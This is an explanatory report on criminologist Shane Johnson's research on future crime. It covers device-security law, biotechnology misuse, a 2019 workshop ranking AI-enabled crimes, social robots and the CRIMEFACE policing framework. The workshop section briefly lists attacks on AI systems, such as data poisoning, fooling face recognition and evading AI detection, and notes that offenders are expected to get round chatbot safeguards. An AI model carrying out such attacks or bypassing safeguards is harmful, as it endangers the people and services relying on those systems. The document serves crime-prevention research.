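The Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022 lets the UK government set security requirements for connected products. Since April 2024, manufacturers selling to British consumers have had to avoid universal default passwords, provide a contact for reports of security flaws and state how long they will supply updates. The last requirement covers information that Johnson's team had found missing for all 270 devices.

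The evidence UCL has published does not show that their work led to the law, though UCL comes close to crediting them with it. UCL's *Digital technologies for societal security*, written before the Act, says that their work had "a fundamental impact on UK policy currently being developed" on connected devices. But UCL removed the passage after this claim from the published version, and the remaining example is of Canadian policy reports that discuss the research. UCL names Irina Brass, Madeline Carr and Leonie Tanczer as members of the expert group that advised DCMS on the 2018 code of practice, but does not name Johnson.

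The government also chose a different policy from the one his experiment supported. It consulted on regulation in May and June 2019, and DCMS refers readers to its report on that consultation for why it did not proceed with a mandatory label. By October 2021 the government preferred a minimum standard for every product, based at first on the top three guidelines in the 2018 code, according to the UK Government's *Impact Assessment* (2021).

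Johnson was involved in the policy work that preceded the Act. He did research with the responsible department, which published his evidence review, and he showed that buyers lacked the information the law now requires. This does not establish that the Act would have been different without him. A minimum standard may be closer to situational prevention than a label is, because it removes the easiest opportunities for crime without relying on shoppers to read the packaging.

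### Biotechnology

Connected devices were already on sale when Johnson studied them. With Mariam Elgabry and the biochemical engineer Darren Nesbeth, he turned to synthetic biology, a technology at an earlier stage. Synthetic biologists redesign living organisms to do useful things, such as signalling the presence of a toxin. The technology is becoming cheap and widely available. Sequencing a human genome cost about $100 million in the early 2000s and just under $1,000 by 2020, and hobbyists can buy kits to use at home.

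The team searched four databases between April and August 2019 for studies of how people might misuse the technology. They found 794 records, or 767 without duplicates, read 177 in full and kept 15. Elgabry screened everything, and her co-authors independently checked a random fifth. The reviewers agreed on about 97% of the titles and abstracts and 90% of the full papers.

The 15 studies described 13 ways to exploit biotechnology, which the team sorted into eight types of crime:

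- bio-discrimination
- cyber-biocrime
- bio-malware
- biohacking
- making drugs at home
- illegal gene editing
- genetic blackmail
- neuro-hacking

Some of these are closer to reality than their names suggest. For instance, researchers have shown that malware stored in synthetic DNA can compromise a computer.

Six of the studies were experiments that tried to find and exploit weaknesses in a system. The other nine were speculative and relied on experts' scenarios. None documented a crime that offenders were already committing, so the review is better evidence of what is technically possible than of what is likely. Only 46% of the 13 exploits depended on technologies characteristic of synthetic biology, which means much of the danger comes from connecting laboratories to the internet. The ransomware attacks that the paper gives as examples of harm also required no biology. One cost Britain's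 National Health Service an estimated £92 million, and another left the forensic company Eurofins with a backlog of almost 20,000 cases.

Elgabry and colleagues applied an extended version of the routine activity approach to prevention. In this version, each ingredient of a crime has someone who can influence it, such as the manager of the laboratory where the crime could happen, and governments and international agencies can influence that person. Regulators can therefore act at several points before anyone knows who the offenders will be. The team also called for ethical hacking, in which people look for weaknesses with permission and report them.

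The same three researchers followed the review with a Delphi study, published in 2022, to go beyond the existing literature. They called it "parallel" because they ran it with two separate groups, one of conventional experts, such as national security professionals, and one of "biohackers", who experiment with biotechnology outside the usual institutions. Comparing the two was sensible, because hobbyists may notice uses that officials would miss. The results are still informed opinion and can't show which of the crimes will happen.

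Johnson has also studied crime threats from cryptocurrencies, according to REPHRAIN, a UK research centre on online harms. During the COVID-19 pandemic, he worked with Bowers, Nick Tilley and the University of Leeds on how the restrictions affected crime, including online crime.

### Appointments, honours and money

Johnson co-directs UCL's Centre for Doctoral Training in Cybersecurity, a £5.4 million programme that opened in 2019. Three departments run its four-year course. Students begin by reviewing the research on questions set by outside bodies such as the Home Office. Johnson is also a member of the Home Office Science Advisory Council. The council's biographies of its members list predictive policing and reducing crime through design among his fields (HOSAC, 2022). He sits on the scientific advisory board of Germany's Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law, and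 received an MBE in the 2024 King's Birthday Honours.

By January 2023 the Dawes Trust, the Centre's original funder, had decided to close in 2026. It continued to support the Centre, with £78,233 for research on online fraud and £74,467 for a study of how people perceive and respond to kitemarks, the quality marks printed on products.

In accounts signed in April 2026, the Dawes Trust listed £200,000 and £50,000 due to the Centre by 30 June 2026, plus the last £37,233 for the kitemark study. It recorded no donations payable to anyone after that date. The £200,000 seems to be a delayed payment rather than a new grant, because the previous year's accounts had already listed it as due by June 2025, and the £50,000 was the only new award to the Centre in the year between.

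Neither the trust nor Webster names a successor. The Centre has had other funding, including UCL's matching funds and PETRAS's contribution to the device research, so it could continue after the trust ends. But project grants usually pay for a defined piece of work, and it may be harder to find a funder for four open-ended PhD scholarships a year on crimes that have not happened yet.

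## From future crime to AI-enabled crime

In February 2019 the Dawes Centre brought 31 people together for a two-day workshop on how criminals might use AI. The participants ranked faked audio and video as the most worrying threat. Lewis Griffin of UCL led the project, and the journal *Crime Science* published the results in 2020.

Johnson had a limited part in the project. He directed the Centre, which funded the work and helped to organise the workshop, but he is not among the paper's four authors. When UCL announced the results, he said as the Centre's director that policymakers needed to anticipate such threats so that they could act before a crime harvest.

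### How the workshop ranked the crimes

Griffin's team first collected examples from academic papers, news reports and fiction, which they treated as a guide to what people were worried about. In some, offenders used AI as a tool, as in blackmail with a deepfake, a convincing fake recording made with AI. In others, they targeted an AI system, as when a thief fools a phone's face recognition. A few needed no working AI, such as a fraudster selling worthless software by calling it AI. The team looked up to 15 years ahead and included acts that were not yet illegal.

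Fourteen of the delegates were academics, ten came from public bodies such as the Home Office and the National Crime Agency, and seven came from companies. They worked in six mixed groups. After a briefing on each theme, the groups rated the organisers' crimes, and any they added themselves, on four scales:

- Harm: the damage to victims or society.
- Criminal profit: how far the crime achieves the offender's aim, which may be money, terror or a ruined reputation.
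- Achievability: how feasible the crime is, given the technology and data it needs.
- Difficulty of defeat: how hard it is to prevent or detect the crime, or to make it unprofitable.

Delegates rated the crimes on each scale separately, so they judged a crime's harm as if it had succeeded, however unlikely success was. For each scale, a group had a grid of 16 spaces in seven columns, with one space in each outer column and four in the middle column. They wrote the crimes on sticky notes and moved them around the grid until they agreed. This is a simple form of Q-sorting, a ranking method in which people have to pick out the extremes but don't need to argue at length about the middle.

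The team scored the columns from −3 to +3, averaged the groups' scores and rescaled them so that the average crime scored zero on each scale. They then combined the four scales:

severity = the lower of (achievability + difficulty of defeat) and (harm + profit)

The first sum represents the chance that the crime succeeds, and the second its impact. Because the lower sum sets the rank, a crime ranks high only if both sums are high. "Market bombing", an attempt to crash a financial market with automated trades, scored high for harm and profit but fell in the middle group because it would be so hard to carry out.

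Audio and video impersonation scored high on all four scales. The delegates imagined, for example, a scammer who video-calls elderly parents with their child's face and voice and asks for money. According to Greatrix, in *AI enabled future crime*, criminals in Mexico had already tried this with actors. Software could already produce convincing fakes that followed a fixed script, and the team expected live ones to come next. They doubted that detection software would keep up, so the only effective defence might be for people to stop trusting what they see and hear. That would also do harm, because people could dismiss genuine evidence as fake.

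A "burglar bot" is a small robot that enters through a letterbox or cat flap to fetch keys or open the door. Its narrow task makes it easier to build than most criminal robots. But it helps with only one burglary at a time, and a cage behind the letterbox stops it.

These invented scores fit those descriptions:

| Crime | Harm | Profit | Achievability | Difficulty of defeat | Harm + profit | Achievability + difficulty | Severity |
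| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Impersonation | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| Burglar bots | −1.6 | −1.2 | 0.3 | −1.1 | −2.8 | −0.8 | −2.8 |

The actual results fell into three broad groups. The team gave the total as 18 crimes but described 20, which is also Greatrix's figure.

| Concern | Crimes |
| --- | --- |
| High | Audio and video impersonation; driverless vehicles as weapons; tailored phishing; disrupting AI-controlled systems; large-scale blackmail; AI-written fake news |
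| Medium | Misuse of military robots; sale of fake "AI" services; data poisoning (corrupting what an AI system learns from); learning-based cyberattacks; autonomous attack drones; online eviction (locking people out of essential services); tricking face recognition; market bombing |
| Low | Exploiting biased algorithms; burglar bots; evading AI detection; fake reviews; AI-assisted stalking; forgery of art or music |

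### Weaknesses of the method

The ranking gives no probabilities. A group that thought every crime on the list far-fetched would still have had to put one in the top column. A score of zero means average for this list, so adding a few far-fetched crimes would have raised the scores of the others.

The sample was also smaller than 31 because each group agreed on a single placement, leaving six rankings. These were too few for the team to analyse how much the groups disagreed. A confident speaker could sway a whole group, unlike in a Delphi study. The organisers supplied most of the crimes and briefed everyone on them first, so the groups' agreement is weak evidence that they chose the right ones.

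The formula double-counts the deaths in a terrorist vehicle attack, as both harm and profit, because harm is the terrorist's aim. In a theft, the victim's distress counts only as harm. Griffin's team acknowledged that harm and profit mean different things for terrorism and embezzlement, and said the combined score was only broadly indicative.

Delegates also gave a lot of weight to scale. They rated stalking low for harm because each offender focuses on one person, although the team recognised that it is extremely damaging to that person. Someone who cared more about the worst harm to a single victim would rank the crimes differently.

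Finally, the workshop took place almost four years before ChatGPT made many people familiar with generative AI, which produces text, images or sound on request. During the workshop, news broke of a text generator that its creators considered potentially too dangerous to release. The team took this as support for scoring fake news as highly achievable, but a workshop held a month earlier might have scored it differently.

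The ranking nevertheless reached Parliament in January 2024, when an MP cited it in the Commons while warning about voice clones and deepfakes, according to Parallel Parliament's *Monday 22nd January 2024* (2024). The team suggested using it more modestly than as a league table, by looking first at crimes that are very harmful but relatively easy to defeat. Driverless vehicles are an example, because the barriers that stop a van with a driver should also stop one without.

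### The ranking against later evidence

Offenders have since used deepfake video to obtain fraudulent bank transfers and multilingual chatbots to handle several romance-scam victims at once, according to *AI, the Evolution and Responses to Crime*, an account of a March 2025 workshop. Some cases involved losses of tens of millions of pounds. They confirm that impersonation is achievable and profitable, but striking cases alone can't show whether it does more damage than the other crimes on the list.

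Fraud statistics don't settle this either. The Crime Survey for England and Wales estimated 3.5 million frauds in the year to March 2023. Advance fee fraud, in which victims pay upfront for something they never get, rose from 60,000 offences to 391,000 in three years. In *Application of AI-based Models for Online Fraud Detection and Analysis*, Papasavva, Johnson and colleagues (2024) attribute this mainly to people's growing reliance on the internet. ChatGPT appeared only in the last few months of that period, so generative AI is unlikely to explain much of the rise. Categories such as advance fee fraud are also defined by the trick used, so offence counts don't show how many offenders used AI.

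Tailored phishing is harder to assess. Phishers send messages that seem to come from a trusted sender to obtain passwords or money. In 2019 most of them sent the same message to huge numbers of people because researching each target took too long. Griffin's team expected AI to remove that limit.

Criminal gangs were already using large numbers of workers to tailor scams to each victim. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) draws on interviews with 145 insiders from the compounds where gangs run romance scams. One explained that workers had to learn each target's job, family background, hobbies and investment experience in the first few conversations, so that the team could decide whether to continue. Most of them (127) described a system for passing victims from one stage to the next. Insiders also described deepfakes and translation by language models. Because the gangs tailored their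 scams before they adopted AI, its contribution is hard to separate. The interviews ended in 2024, so they can't show how far the gangs have automated since.

In *AI and Serious Online Crime*, Burton (2025) judged that criminals' use of AI was still at an early stage but accelerating, particularly in financial crime, phishing, romance scams and child sexual abuse material. The report called for an AI Crime Taskforce within the National Crime Agency, according to Lancaster University's *UK law enforcement inadequately equipped to tackle AI-enabled crime*.

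Burton's list shows a serious gap in the 2020 ranking, which had no category for AI-generated child sexual abuse images. By March 2025 there were cases involving thousands of these images. No scoring method could have corrected this, because the groups could only rank crimes that someone had thought of. The reasoning for ranking forgery lowest was also incomplete. The team pointed out that AI could not produce a physical painting that would get past an auction house, but that limit never applied to fake music, which they had put in the same category.

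None of this shows whether the high rating for driverless vehicles as weapons was right, because Burton's report covers online crime and a few years without an attack would be weak evidence about something rare and severe. Brown, Johnson and Tuptuk later warned in *A scoping study* that connected and autonomous vehicles could be vulnerable to many kinds of crime unless developers build in protection from the start.

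### Social robots

The AI report was meant to be the first in a series on new technologies. A later project dealt with social robots, which move around and interact with people, for example as companions for older people. The Centre invited experts to an event at a Buckinghamshire hotel on 2 and 3 December 2024 to discuss a literature review and help turn it into a catalogue of crimes and countermeasures. The trade body techUK, which advertised the event, listed the deputy director, Lorenzo Pasculli, as the contact.

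Two papers match this plan closely and probably resulted from it, although their abstracts do not mention the Centre. *Social Robots and Future Crime* reviews 388 academic and other articles and identifies 17 countermeasures and 18 types of crime, including fraud, trespassing, espionage and abuse of the robots themselves. For *Anticipating Crime and Security Risks Enabled by Social Robots*, 21 experts spent two days ranking 21 threats by severity and 17 countermeasures by how promising they were to implement.

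The experts were most concerned that offenders would exploit people's trust in a robot to defraud them, or use robots for spreading hate or disinformation or for harassment, stalking and coercive control. In 2019 the delegates had ranked AI-assisted stalking near the bottom of their list. The two lists aren't directly comparable, but a robot in the home gives a controlling partner constant access to the victim, so a higher rating seems reasonable even if each case has only one victim.

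Ranking countermeasures improved on the AI workshop, which had left them out of its formal aims. The most promising were cybersecurity, risk assessment before robots reach the market, and registration or identity markers for each robot. Registration would help police trace a robot that a stranger had used for fraud, but it would do much less for someone whose abuser is the robot's registered owner.

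### Johnson on AI and the police

In *Facing the Future of Crime*, an article for *The Political Quarterly*, Johnson and Kate Bowers use AI and quantum computing as examples to show how new technology creates opportunities for crime. They then ask how police should decide which technologies to adopt.

In a shorter version of the article, Bowers and Johnson call the pace of change in generative AI "quite startling". They expect offenders to find ways around the safeguards on chatbots such as ChatGPT. The crimes they list are impersonation for fraud (including fake kidnappings), driverless cars used as weapons, large-scale phishing, fake news and blackmail. These are five of the six crimes that ranked high in 2020, so the article is not independent support for that ranking.

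The pair welcome the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries signed at the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, but think governments should ideally have acted almost five years earlier. That would have been around the time of the Centre's workshop. They also say that technological change may have unintended consequences that pose "existential threats", but they don't name a technology or develop the point. The AI dangers they then discuss are mainly crimes that people commit using AI.

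Quantum computing supports their case for acting early. A criminal group or hostile state can copy encrypted data today and keep it until a quantum computer can decrypt it. Defences introduced only once that computer exists will not protect data that has already been copied.

### CRIMEFACE

Bowers and Johnson also want police to use new technology, but think UK forces have historically been ill prepared for it. Because EMMIE covers only measures already tried, they proposed CRIMEFACE, a nine-part framework, as a first attempt to list what police should find out about a new technology.

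The British government has since expanded its plans for police AI by launching PoliceAI in June 2026, a national hub to speed up investigations and automate paperwork, which could free 3,000 officers for other duties, according to IBTimes UK's *PoliceAI* (2026). Under CRIMEFACE, that estimate would help answer the question of value for money, but a force would still need evidence on the other eight questions.

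Software that detects fraud in text is a good test of the framework because Johnson has worked on it. He is a co-investigator and adviser on a project at UCL and Anglia Ruskin University to build such tools, according to The Police Foundation's *Identifying data sources and developing AI-based solutions to analyse online fraud*. Developers typically give a model examples of fraudulent and honest messages, and it learns which patterns of language distinguish them. Papasavva and colleagues, including Johnson, reviewed 223 studies of these methods, covering 16 kinds of fraud. The table applies CRIMEFACE to these tools, using the review's findings where relevant.

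| Part of CRIMEFACE | Question for police | Fraud-detection software |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Crime reduction | Does it reduce crime? | Accuracy in sorting messages does not show how much fraud it prevents |
| Reactions | Will the public trust it? | People may want to know why it flagged a message |
| Implementation | Can the force run it? | Staff may need a separate model for each kind of fraud |
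| Misuse | Could it backfire? | Fraudsters change their methods to get past new defences |
| Economics | Is it worth the money? | Staff must spend time checking false alarms |
| Future-proofing | Will it go out of date? | Models that learned from old scams become less effective |
| Adaptability | Will it work on other problems? | A model for one scam is unlikely to work well on another |
| Context | Does the setting change the result? | Slang and regional language make messages harder to analyse |
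| Ethics | Is it fair and lawful? | Researchers often fail to discuss bias in their data |

On this evidence, a force should be wary of buying one detector for all fraud. It should also be wary of advertised accuracy, because Papasavva and colleagues found that some researchers reported only selected measures of performance. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 messages are scams. A detector that never flags anything is right about the other 9,900, so it is 99% accurate but catches no fraud. One that catches 90 of the scams but wrongly flags 5% of the honest messages, or 495, is more useful but only about 95% accurate. Somebody would still have to check the messages it flags, about 85% of which are honest.

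Public reaction may depend on how police use the tool. INTERACT's *public views on live chat* (2024) reports that people value fair treatment from both police chatbots and officers, but recognise it more easily in a human. They were also more positive about reporting less serious crimes online. Fraud victims may therefore more readily accept software that sorts their reports than a chatbot that answers them, though INTERACT's findings concern only the chatbot.

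In CRIMEFACE, adaptability and context overlap somewhat, since both concern whether a tool will work elsewhere. CRIMEFACE also accepts that there will rarely be hard data on new technology, and suggests expert consensus, public surveys and citizen panels instead. Expert consensus has the same weaknesses as the 2019 workshop. Police can often get better evidence about a fraud detector. Before buying one, a force could run it on last month's messages and count the scams it caught and the genuine messages it flagged.
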